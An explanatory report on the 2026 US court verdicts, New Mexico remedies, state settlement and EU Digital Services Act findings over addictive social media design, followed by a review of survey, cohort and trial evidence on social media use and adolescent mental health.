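On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent towards a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. She testified that she withdrew from friends and family, ran to the school bathroom to check her likes, and developed depression and a distorted view of her body. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. Snapchat and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

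Section 230, a US law, protects companies from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers attacked the design of the apps, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. According to Michigan Public, the jurors had to decide whether compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her struggles and whether defective design directly caused her distress, but not whether the companies created her problems.

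The companies pointed to the plaintiff's medical records, which indicated abuse at home, and to her therapist, who had never recorded social media as a factor. Meta said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Google said that YouTube was a streaming service, not a social media site. The verdict survived a challenge in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

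### Why one verdict does not settle the science

In an American civil trial, the plaintiff generally has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. (California requires stronger proof, "clear and convincing" evidence, of the conduct that justifies punitive damages.) A juror who considered all the evidence and thought it 60% likely that Instagram had contributed substantially to a girl's depression should therefore find for the girl. A scientist with the same confidence in a theory would call it unproven and plan another study. Both would be right, because a court has to decide the case in front of it, while a scientist can wait.

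Nobody can observe how K.G.M. would have grown up with the same troubles at home but without Instagram. An experiment with 2,000 teenagers gets around this by comparing group averages, but a jury can only judge which account of her life is more believable.

She also wasn't a typical user. Her case was a bellwether, or test case, for about 2,000 other lawsuits, and people generally sue because something has gone badly wrong. Even if every plaintiff deserved to win, their cases would provide little evidence about the average teenager.

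A small average effect can still include substantial harm to people like her. Suppose that an app lowers the mood of 2% of its users by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect anyone else. The average drop is 0.02 standard deviations, which most trials would fail to detect. If ten million teenagers used the app, 200,000 would have a genuine complaint. A court could be right to compensate one of them even if researchers had correctly reported almost no effect on average.

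The verdict also doesn't separate the effects of ranking or limited self-control from those of other factors. Her lawyers challenged many features together, and much of her testimony concerned likes, filters and comparing herself with other people, which might have hurt even a girl with excellent self-control. But she began using the apps at ages when self-control is far from mature, so the case is better evidence about primary-school children than about 17-year-olds.

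Throughout the trial, the companies insisted that no scientific proof shows social media causes mental health problems. A civil court requires less certainty than scientific proof. The verdict against the companies is poor evidence of whether their apps are safe, as a verdict in their favour would have been. Juries can judge more reliably what executives knew, because they can read the executives' messages and watch lawyers question them.

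### New Mexico

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's law against unfair business practices. The jurors counted 75,000 violations and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each.

They counted people under 18 who either used the platform because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the alleged risks or would have stayed away if it had. This measures deception, so it would exclude a child who knew all the risks, joined anyway and then couldn't stop scrolling, but include one who could easily put the phone down but would have stayed away if they had known about sexual predators.

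Judge Biedscheid's decision in August came closer to the critics' claim. In a second phase, without a jury, he considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. Meta had compared itself to a factory, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop polluting but not to close. Biedscheid accepted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as its pollution.

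The judge found that Meta designed its platforms to capture attention, "including by taking advantage of teenagers' developing brains and encouraging problematic use". This is close to a finding of exploitation, and the internal records reasonably support the part about what Meta knew. But the judgment cites no evidence that engagement ranking increases unwanted time on the platforms more for teenagers with weak self-control than for others.

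The legal test for causation was also fairly broad. Biedscheid applied an instruction under which something is a cause if it contributes to the harm as a significant link and the harm would not have occurred without it, even if other causes also played a part. He acknowledged that abuse, poverty and violence also damage young people in New Mexico, that teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Instagram, and that Meta's services have real benefits. In his view, none of this excused the company, which had to take the state's teenagers as it found them, including those already vulnerable.

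### The dispute over the numbers

Much of the evidence on the size of the harm came from Zachary Ward, an expert in health science who analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's students. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they wouldn't have had without social media. Among children with any concern, he attributed 21% of cases to social media. These figures imply that nearly half the age group had a concern, so the category must be broad. He also attributed 26% of cases of depressive symptoms and 15% of cases of sleeping less than eight hours to social media.

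An invented example shows how such a fraction can arise. Among 1,000 teenagers, 400 use social media heavily and 600 lightly. Depressive symptoms affect 30% of the heavy users and 20% of the light users, or 120 teenagers in each group. If the heavy users had the light users' rate, only 80 of them would have symptoms. The 40 extra cases are 17% of all 240 cases.

This calculation assumes that social media caused the whole gap. If half of the gap arose because unhappy teenagers spend more time online, the fraction drops to 8%. Ward reviewed studies with stronger designs and adjusted for other differences between students that the survey had recorded. But adjustment can't remove the effect of something the survey didn't ask about.

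Meta's experts said that studies did not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harm. One of them was Laurence Steinberg, a leading defender of the dual-systems account, which holds that teenagers have strong urges and immature self-control. Critics of feeds often rely on this account, but a person can evidently accept it without believing that social media makes teenagers ill.

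Biedscheid rejected this testimony as too restrictive and preferred to consider the evidence as a whole, including what teachers and doctors had seen. His approach has some merit, because researchers can't run an experiment in which children in randomly chosen states grow up without Instagram. But teachers and doctors see the children who are in trouble, and they can't easily tell what those children would have been like without social media. The judge also noted that none of the three experts regularly treated patients, but that has little bearing on whether they can interpret a study of thousands of teenagers.

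He added that he would have reached his conclusion on public health and safety even without the percentages. He thought features that count popularity and encourage use at all hours were highly likely to increase anxiety, depression and sleep deprivation. His judgement about the direction of the effect is plausible, but it doesn't help estimate the size.

### What the judge ordered

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the nuisance. The money is for services, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment, though some news reports call it a fine. He refused to fund the state's 15-year plan because it would have covered harms that don't yet exist.

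The judge also limited minors to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'* reports. The state had asked for a 90-hour limit, according to KVIA's *$375 Million landmark verdict against Meta; judge rejects request to postpone trial* (2026).

The limit of 90 hours a month, or three hours a day, restricts extreme use but does nothing about the ordinary failure to stop that the critics describe. A girl who meant to watch for ten minutes every night and stayed for an hour would use 30 hours a month, so the limit would never affect her. It would affect the heaviest users, such as the top 1% of New Mexico's teenagers on Facebook, who spend at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month, according to Meta's data.

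Restrictions on notifications may do more, because they could reduce how often teenagers open the apps without planning to. Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* lists these restrictions among the requirements, which run for five years.

Judge Biedscheid reportedly left the ranking of feeds, the part of the apps most central to the critics' argument, unchanged. The state had sought changes to the recommendation systems, but according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), he thought that ordering them could conflict with Section 230 and with constitutional protection of free speech. He had already ruled that Section 230 didn't block the case, because the state was complaining about design rather than about users' posts. Apparently he thought it safer to make Meta pay for the effects of its design than to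 tell it how to order a feed.

The orders apply only in New Mexico. Meta has no deadline for introducing the new features and has said it will appeal, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

### The settlement with 47 states

Later in August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle claims by 47 states. The agreement ended a trial over teenage social media addiction (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

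The settlement, though very large, is not a finding of wrongdoing. A company that thought it had a 20% chance of losing $100 billion would face an expected loss of $20 billion, so paying $17 billion to end the case would make sense even if it believed it had done nothing wrong. The settlement shows that Meta took the risk of losing seriously, but not whether it feared the evidence, the jury or further months of publicity.

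### The European Commission's findings

The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, issued three preliminary findings in 2026 that concern how feeds hold attention.

| Finding | Features named | Changes sought |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, February | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, personalised recommendations | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender |
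| Instagram and Facebook, July | The same four | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, and make the recommender less engagement-oriented |
| TikTok, November | The recommender behind the "For You" feed | Stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on stated preferences, improve user controls and test the algorithm regularly |

The legal standard here differs from the one in the American trials. In *Addictive design on online platforms*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) point out that the Act doesn't use the term "addictive design". It requires large platforms to assess the risks their services pose, including risks to minors and to mental well-being, and to take effective measures against them. A company can break these rules by failing to assess the risks, without harming any user. So even a final decision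 against TikTok would not measure harm.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says that constantly rewarding users with new videos puts their brains into "autopilot mode" and that, according to scientific research, this may lead to compulsive behaviour and reduce self-control. The autopilot claim fits the Danish experiment, in which a six-second wait prevented more than half of teenagers' visits to social media apps. The claim that feeds reduce self-control has much weaker support, because few studies have the design needed to test it.

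The Commission makes a stronger case when it says that TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok already collects such data. The Commission also concludes that TikTok's time-management tools are too easy to dismiss, which is consistent with the 1.4% fall in TikTok's own test. TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform, according to Gizmodo's *EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*.

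The case against Meta is similar. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) accuses the company of disregarding information about minors' use at night. It also concludes that Meta's time tools, including those switched on by default for teenagers, don't meaningfully reduce use, and that parental controls work only for parents with enough time and technical skill. For both companies, the Commission drew on internal data and documents, a review of published research, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. But its announcement about Meta gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is.

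Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a legal commentary, calls the basis for the Meta findings contestable and suggests that they make more sense as strategy and symbolism. The Commission may well be using a general duty to assess risks to obtain design changes that European legislators never specified. This objection concerns the Commission's authority and leaves open whether the changes would help children.

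The November findings concerned the ranking itself. According to Martin, officials analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, reasoning that one video about dieting may be harmless while hundreds in a row are not. They found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. Adolescents interviewed by the University of Bristol had made similar complaints. The officials are keeping their methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for the tests, which also prevents other researchers from repeating them.

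Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying the button fails because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over users' "choice to see less of certain content". If the Commission is right, TikTok gives more weight to what people do in the moment than to what they ask for on reflection.

Removing watch time from the ranking could change a feed considerably. In the earlier example, video B ranked above video A because of its watch time. Without those points, A would have 5 and B 2, so the feed would show A first. The system would also lose the signal it used to learn to show prank videos to a tired girl at eleven at night. It could still learn from her likes, which are also a form of engagement, but pressing a button takes a little more deliberation than not swiping away. Nobody has published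 a trial of this change on children.

TikTok said that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distorted how its platform works, and that it gives users direct and intuitive control. The company can now examine the evidence and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights group, counts this as the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok and notes that none has yet had far-reaching consequences for the company (*EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch*, 2026).

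The Commission has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Because of the word "solely", a company might comply with the wording by giving a small weight to users' stated preferences in a score otherwise based on watch time and likes, while still showing a 13-year-old almost the same feed.

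## What surveys and cohort studies show about use and mental health

Researchers have argued for years about whether social media makes teenagers ill, the question in dispute in New Mexico. Most of their evidence comes from surveys that ask young people how long they spend on social media and how they feel. Heavier users tend to report being slightly unhappier. Researchers disagree about how large the difference is and whether social media causes it.

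### Thousands of analyses at once

In January 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski of the University of Oxford published an analysis that people still cite as evidence that screens do teenagers little harm. The university's press release gave the main result in its title, *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing, new study finds* (2019). Orben explains the method in *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her doctoral thesis.

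Researchers analysing a large survey have to choose which questions measure well-being, which measure technology use, and what else to adjust for. Different choices can give different results, and a researcher may report only the result that suits her. Specification-curve analysis addresses this by running all the defensible analyses, or a large sample of them.

1. List the choices. One American survey had five questions about sadness and suicidal thoughts, which can be combined in 31 ways. With two ways of scoring them, three measures of technology use, and the option of adjusting for background or not, there are 31 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 372 analyses.
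2. Run each analysis and record how many standard deviations (SD) well-being changes for each extra SD of technology use.
3. Rank the results from most negative to most positive and find the median.
4. Repeat the process on 500 artificial versions of the data in which technology and well-being have no link, to check whether chance could explain the results.

Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed two American surveys and one British one, covering 355,358 adolescents between 2007 and 2016, in many different ways to see how much the results depended on the choice of analysis. The British survey allowed more than 600 million analyses, too many to run, so they ran 20,004. The median association between technology use and well-being was −0.035 in one American survey, −0.005 in the other and −0.032 in the British one. Chance could not explain the negative results, but technology use accounted for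 at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06.

"At most" refers to the median analysis in each survey, and some reasonable analyses gave larger figures. For social media alone, the median British analysis explained 0.9% of the variation. The British results varied a good deal with the choice of analysis.

| Analyses of the British survey | Median association with well-being |
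|---|---|
| All | −0.032 |
| Social media only | −0.056 |
| Adolescents rated their own well-being | −0.046 |
| Caregivers rated it | less than 0.001 |
| No adjustment for background | −0.068 |
| Adjustment for background | −0.005 |

Orben also found that, in one American survey, eating potatoes had a negative link with well-being almost as large as technology's, while the link with being bullied was more than four times as large. In the British survey, wearing glasses had a larger negative link than technology did. These well-known comparisons show only that the correlation is small. The link with glasses needn't mean that glasses make teenagers unhappy, and a similar correlation for social media could come from a real effect on a few people or from no effect at all.

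### What the average left out

Critics led by the psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt replied that Orben and Przybylski's choices had hidden a larger problem. *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* points out that several studies reporting small associations had combined digital media with television, which has a weaker link with well-being, so their averages are a poor guide to Instagram's link with well-being.

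The same article objects to adjusting for things that social media may itself change. Suppose a girl watches videos until midnight, comes to dislike school because she is tired, and becomes unhappy. An analysis that compares her only with girls who dislike school equally will miss part of the harm. But she may instead have disliked school first and turned to her phone because of it, in which case the adjustment is right. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the survey, so neither side's choice is clearly correct.

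The relationship between use and well-being is also curved. Teenagers who use no digital media are often slightly worse off than those who use it for about an hour a day, and beyond that point well-being declines as use rises. A correlation fits a straight line to this curve, so it understates the decline among heavy users. Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, made this objection to a second paper by Orben and Przybylski. In Orben and Przybylski's main dataset, Twenge and colleagues found that twice as many heavy users of social media as light users were depressed, and the pattern was clearest among girls.

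Depression can be twice as common among heavy users as among light users even when use explains only 0.4% of the variation in depression. For example, if 45 of 900 light users (5%) and 10 of 100 heavy users (10%) are depressed, the correlation between heavy use and depression is only 0.07, so use explains 0.4% of the variation. The correlation is low mainly because most depressed teenagers are light users and most heavy users aren't depressed.

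When critics reran the analysis on the same three surveys with girls and social media considered separately, they found median associations between −0.11 and −0.24, which would explain roughly 1% to 6% of the variation. *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being* (2022), which used a different statistical method, also found a stronger negative association for girls when teenagers rated their own well-being. But when parents rated it, heavier social media use was associated with slightly better well-being.

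The critics are right that an average over television, games and social media is a poor guide to social media alone. But the larger correlations they found between social media use and unhappiness don't show that social media causes unhappiness, because these analyses compared different people at a single point in time.

### Six more cases per hundred

Cohort studies follow the same people for years, so they can at least show whether heavy use came before the symptoms. Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, followed 1,195 children in Melbourne from about the age of 9. Each year from age 12 to 18, they reported how long they spent on social media on a normal school day. The researchers compared those who spent more than two hours with those who spent less than one, and looked at their mental health a year later. They adjusted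 for the previous year's symptoms, sleep, exercise, bullying, parental support and social media use.

A year later, 6.3 more adolescents per 100 had high depressive symptoms among heavier users than among lighter ones (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9). The published figures imply rates of roughly 28 per 100 among heavier users and 22 among lighter ones. If social media caused the difference, there was one extra case for every 16 heavier users (100 ÷ 6.3), with a confidence interval from one in 10 to one in 37. In a typical group of 16 heavier users, four or five would have high symptoms, and most of those would have had them even with lighter use.

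This difference is about the same size as a correlation of 0.06, though it sounds more worrying. If the two groups were equally large, rates of 22% and 28% would give a correlation of about 0.07. The Australian result is therefore compatible with Orben and Przybylski's estimate, and shows that a correlation that small can mean a difference of six children in every hundred.

Heavier users also had a higher risk of poor well-being, by 4.9 per 100. Across the whole sample, the results for anxiety were inconclusive and those for self-harm showed no clear pattern.

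As with the New Mexico estimates, adjustment can't remove differences that the study didn't measure, such as how strictly parents enforce bedtimes. 79% of the participants had at least one answer missing over the eleven surveys, so the results also depend partly on how well a statistical model estimated those answers.

### Comparing adolescents with themselves

Two larger studies used a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model to try to remove stable differences between people. The model estimates each adolescent's usual levels of social media use and symptoms, and how far she is above or below them each year. It then tests whether higher-than-usual use in one year predicts higher-than-usual symptoms the next, and vice versa.

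In *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each other over time*, Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) analysed surveys of 25,629 pupils in Greater Manchester, taken each autumn from 2021 to 2023. The pupils were about 12 and a half at the start. Those who generally used social media more also tended to have more symptoms of anxiety and depression, with a correlation of 0.27 for girls and 0.12 for boys. But when a pupil used social media more than usual one year, this did not predict more symptoms the next year, and having more symptoms than usual did not predict heavier use.

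Imprecision alone doesn't explain this result, because for girls the upper end of the confidence interval is an increase of only about 0.01 SD in the following year's symptoms for each extra hour of daily use. Separating passive scrolling from chatting and posting made little difference, except that boys who scrolled more in the first year had slightly fewer symptoms in the second.

Nagata, Otmar and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, applied the same kind of model to data on 11,876 American children from the ABCD Study, who were 9 or 10 when it began. Unusually high use in the second survey predicted more depressive symptoms a year later, with a standardised effect of 0.07 (0.01 to 0.12). The effect was 0.09 (0.04 to 0.14) over the following year. There was no clear effect between the first and second surveys, and depressive symptoms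 never predicted later use.

The disagreement is partly about which effects are worth mentioning. Nagata and colleagues call 0.07 and 0.09 medium effects, using benchmarks drawn from similar studies. Cheng and colleagues cite the same benchmarks but consider anything below 0.10 probably not meaningful. By that rule, the American results would probably not be meaningful either.

The American children were also younger and used social media far less, averaging about 13 minutes a day in the second survey and 41 in the third. At those levels, a child's unusually heavy year may often be the year she got her first phone or account. Starting social media may be harder on a child than adding an hour to an established habit. But children may also get phones when they change schools or reach puberty, either of which could affect their mood.

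The same model can also exclude real harm from its estimate. Suppose a girl starts spending three hours a day on social media at 11 and is unhappier because of it until she is 15. In a study that begins when she is 12, both the three hours and the unhappiness look like her usual level, so the model excludes them. The Melbourne study would count this harm, but its results would also be more easily distorted by a girl whose long-standing troubles at home explain both her use and her mood.

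The surveys were also a year apart, so they could miss shorter-lived effects. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media*, a journalist's assessment of the Manchester study, gives the example of a teenager who spends the spring comparing herself unfavourably with others, unfollows some accounts and feels better by the autumn survey. Pupils who used social media more than usual tended to have more symptoms than usual in the same survey, which suggests that something is happening within the year. For girls, this correlation was 0.20 in the first survey but only 0.04 in the last.

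Two of the Manchester researchers later wrote that banning social media for under-16s was unlikely to affect teenagers' mental health in the long term. Platformer fairly objects that this goes beyond their data. Their study shows that ordinary changes in a pupil's hours on social media don't predict her symptoms a year later. It doesn't show what would happen if nobody in her class had an account.

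### A hundred evenings

Daily surveys can detect effects that fade within a year. For *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (2025), Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues sent questionnaires to 479 Dutch adolescents aged 14 to 18 every evening for 100 days in early 2023. Participants checked their phone's records for the time they had spent on their three main platforms. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how happy they had felt, how satisfied they had been with themselves and how close they had felt to their friends.

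On days when adolescents used social media more than usual, they were less happy (−0.08), less satisfied with themselves (−0.09) and less close to their friends (−0.06). These effects are small; on days with about an hour and a half of extra use, happiness ratings were roughly 1 point lower out of 100.

The results differed more by platform.

| Platform | Happiness | Satisfaction with self | Closeness to friends |
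|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| YouTube | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Instagram | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Snapchat | 0.03 | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.09 |
| WhatsApp | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.17 |

The three platforms with negative results rely most on recommended content, while the other two are used mainly for messaging. Critics of ranked feeds would expect this pattern. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the algorithms, the idealised images and the time lost to scrolling may all contribute.

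But participants reported their use and their mood for the same day, so the study can't show which came first. If a boy spends Saturday alone because his friends are away, he will probably watch more YouTube and feel less close to them that evening. If he spends it arranging a party, he will send more WhatsApp messages and feel closer. Days like these would produce much the same table even if neither app affected him.

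The study claims that social media had a wholly or mainly negative effect on 60% of the adolescents. In *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?*, Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024) had earlier criticised this way of describing individuals, arguing that some variation between people is almost inevitable and that researchers shouldn't use a model designed to describe a group to draw conclusions about each member.

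Chance is a serious problem for this classification. The researchers classed any effect beyond 0.05 as positive or negative, but with an average of 92 evenings per person, they could estimate one person's correlation only to within about 0.1 either way. If social media had the same effect on every adolescent's happiness, −0.08, simple individual estimates would still put about 61% of them in the negative group, 28% in the neutral group and 11% in the positive group. The study reported 64%, 24% and 11%. Its model reduces such errors by pulling individual estimates towards the average, so some of the variation is probably real. Even so, a parent couldn't rely on the model to learn which group her child belongs to.

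### Which comes first, and what causes both

Unhappy teenagers may turn to social media for company or distraction. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms* (Puukko, Hietajärvi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,891 Finnish adolescents five times between the ages of 13 and 19. Depressive symptoms predicted small increases in active social media use, but use did not predict later symptoms. So one large within-person study found that use predicted later symptoms, this one found that symptoms predicted later use, and the Manchester study found neither.

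Haidt expects earlier social media use to predict later depression, partly through social comparison. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, a review of six longitudinal studies in his newsletter After Babel, compares this view with that of the psychologist Candice Odgers, who debated the question with him in 2024. The studies described here don't settle the question. They differ in participants' age, country, decade and questionnaire, and any of these differences could affect the results.

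Something else may also cause both the use and the distress. Tsomokos (2025), in *Adolescent social media use and psychiatric outcomes*, analysed 8,913 members of the British cohort that Orben had used. At 11, they said how often they visited sites "such as Facebook or Bebo". Those who used such sites at all had 25% higher odds of serious distress at 17 and 44% higher odds of a diagnosis of depression or anxiety. Neither link was statistically significant after adjustment for family income, the mother's education and mental health, the child's own difficulties at 7 and other background factors. Only the link with having attempted suicide remained, with 34% higher odds (11% to 61%).

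Tsomokos also looked for ways early use might lead to later distress. At 14, children who had used social media more at 11 went to sleep later, were less happy with their appearance and trusted other people less, and each of these predicted more distress at 17. These links were extremely weak. An extra SD of use at 11 predicted 0.010 SD more distress through later sleep and 0.012 SD more through self-image, while the total effect was close to zero. The sleep finding is the closest evidence in these studies to the case of the 13-year-old who stays up watching videos, but nobody asked the children whether social media had kept them awake.

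### Errors in reported hours

In most of these studies, adolescents estimate their own use. *Adolescents’ online communication and well-being* cites research concluding that such estimates are not a valid substitute for objective measures.

Random errors in teenagers' estimates of their time on social media make a real association with well-being look smaller. Suppose the true correlation between time and well-being is −0.15, and teenagers' estimates have a correlation of 0.4 with their actual time. If the errors are unrelated to well-being, the correlation in a survey will be −0.15 × 0.4 = −0.06. A small result may therefore be partly due to poor measurement.

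Errors that depend on mood, by contrast, can create an apparent link between use and unhappiness even if there is none. A girl who feels low may think she has wasted the whole day on her phone and report four hours when she used it for three. This could help explain why the association in the British survey disappeared when caregivers rated the adolescents' well-being. But caregivers also miss things, and a 14-year-old may hide her unhappiness from them.

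The American result is harder to explain this way, because the children reported their hours and their caregivers reported the symptoms. Better records of use don't always show a stronger link. *Connected but at Risk* (Marano, Lisci and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 studies, describes a daily diary study in which phones logged the time spent on social media. The diary study found no consistent link between logged time and body dissatisfaction, whether it compared different people or the same person on different days.

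### Girls, boys and younger adolescents

The link between social media use and symptoms is often stronger in girls than in boys, as it was in Manchester. The survey study *Does gender matter?* also found a strong association in girls, which became steeper at higher levels of use. But *Social media behaviors and symptoms of anxiety and depression*, a report on a cohort aged 10 to 16, notes that other studies find no such difference.

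The Melbourne results make boys seem more affected than girls in relative terms but not in absolute terms. Heavier use went with a 49% higher risk of high depressive symptoms in boys and a 22% higher risk in girls. But girls had a much higher risk to begin with, so the absolute increases were practically the same, at 5.8 extra cases per 100 boys and 6.7 per 100 girls.

Age made a larger difference. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that at 12 and 13, heavier use was associated with 10.8 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 girls and 7.2 more per 100 boys. When they found increased risks at later ages, the increases were about half as large. They suggest that younger adolescents are less able to cope with bullying and with comparing themselves to idealised images. Coping with these experiences is a kind of self-regulation, but a different kind from being able to stop watching.

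Both estimates for the youngest group are very uncertain, and the interval for girls runs from 2.7 to 18.9. Few children of that age used social media for more than two hours a day, so those who did may have been unusual in other ways. Vijayakumar and colleagues note that several earlier cohort studies found no difference by age. The pattern is plausible and fits the American findings but is not yet well established.

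### Hours of use and ranked feeds

Nearly all of these studies measured only how much adolescents used social media, so they test whether use does harm, but not whether ranked feeds cause that harm.

Some of the harm may not depend on hours of use or on the compulsive use described earlier. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use predicts increases in early adolescents' depressive symptoms* found that symptoms grew in the adolescents who reacted most strongly to seeing people who seemed better off, and that social media use did not predict the increase. A ranked feed may show an adolescent more such people, but so may a chronological feed of classmates' holiday photographs.

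The Melbourne children were 12 and 13 in about 2015 and 2016, when Instagram was only beginning to rank its feed and TikTok was not yet available in Australia. The largest associations in that study therefore come from the years when its participants saw the least algorithmic ranking. Because all the children were born at about the same time, the study can't separate the effects of growing older from the effects of changes in the apps. To find out whether ranked feeds are worse for 12-year-olds than unranked ones, researchers would have to record what appears on children's screens as well as how long they look at it.

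## What happens when people are assigned to use less

Surveys don't show whether heavy users would feel better if they used social media less. Researchers have tested this in dozens of randomised trials, and on average the people assigned to cut down felt slightly better afterwards than those who weren't. But nearly all the participants were adults or university students, and most cut down for only a few weeks while their friends carried on as usual.

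### How the trials work

*Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out* (2025) reports a fairly typical trial. Davis and Goldfield randomly assigned 220 emotionally distressed students to limit social media to 60 minutes a day for three weeks or to carry on as usual. Those who cut down reported less depression, anxiety and fear of missing out, and more sleep.

In other trials, researchers ask people to stop using social media altogether or to give up only one app. Most of these trials last one to three weeks. Researchers often recruit through advertisements and posters or at a single university, so they get people who are willing to give up social media, some of whom probably already wanted to.

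Participants in these trials know whether they have been assigned to use less social media, because there is no equivalent of the placebo that hides who is getting the drug in a drug trial. Most of these trials measure mood by asking people about it, so expectations could account for part of the benefit.

### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

The largest experiment reduces this problem by asking everyone to quit for at least a week. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. All were adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week, so the experiment measures the effect of five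 extra weeks away.

Afterwards, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious. Staying off Facebook improved their combined score by 0.060 standard deviations (SD), and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. Either effect would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. For comparison, psychological programmes designed to improve well-being, such as mindfulness courses, improve it by 0.27 SD on average.

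The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain, because it no longer met the researchers' threshold for significance once they corrected for the 61 outcomes in the wider project.

The effect may be larger than average for young women. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the score by 0.111 SD, more than twice the effect in any other group. This fits the common worry about Instagram and girls, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.062). Leaving Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger people.

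Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, criticised the experiment in Reason (2025). He objected that the three questions are not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety. This is fair, and the result shouldn't be read as a finding about clinical depression. He also objected that we can learn little about everyday use from the weeks before an election. This objection is weaker, because politics made up only about 6% of what people viewed on Facebook in 2020, and the benefit was not significantly larger for people who were more politically active.

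A bigger concern is who took part, since fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the experiment. Meta employees were also among the researchers, although the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

Allcott and colleagues also checked what they would have found without random assignment, using the same data to compare different people with each other and then the same people over time. Both methods gave estimates that differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. Surveys and cohort studies of teenagers may be wrong in the same way, including those that compare adolescents with themselves.

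### One set of studies, several averages

In 2024 Ferguson published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 27 social media experiments into a weighted average. The average benefit of using less was 0.088 standard deviations (SD), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197. Because the interval included zero, he concluded that experiments did not support the claim that social media affects mental health. In a tweet he has since deleted, he went further and wrote that "reducing social media time has NO impact on mental health". His interval doesn't support that, because it is also compatible with a benefit of nearly 0.2 SD.

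Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch replied in After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (2024) that Ferguson had averaged together very different studies. Some asked people to cut down for a month, some asked them to quit for a day, and some had them look at Facebook in a laboratory for ten minutes. Heavy users who quit may suffer withdrawal for the first week or two, so Haidt and Rausch argued that only the longer trials test their theory.

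The statistician's reply came from Jané (2024), in *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1*, who reanalysed the same groups with a method that makes more allowance for uncertainty when there are few studies. The table gives both sets of averages in SD, with 95% confidence intervals. Positive numbers mean that less social media was better. (The two analyses classify one study differently.)

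| Kind of study | After Babel | Jané |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks or more | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.26) | 0.18 (−0.005 to 0.36) |
| One week | 0.08 (−0.21 to 0.37) | 0.15 (−0.10 to 0.41) |
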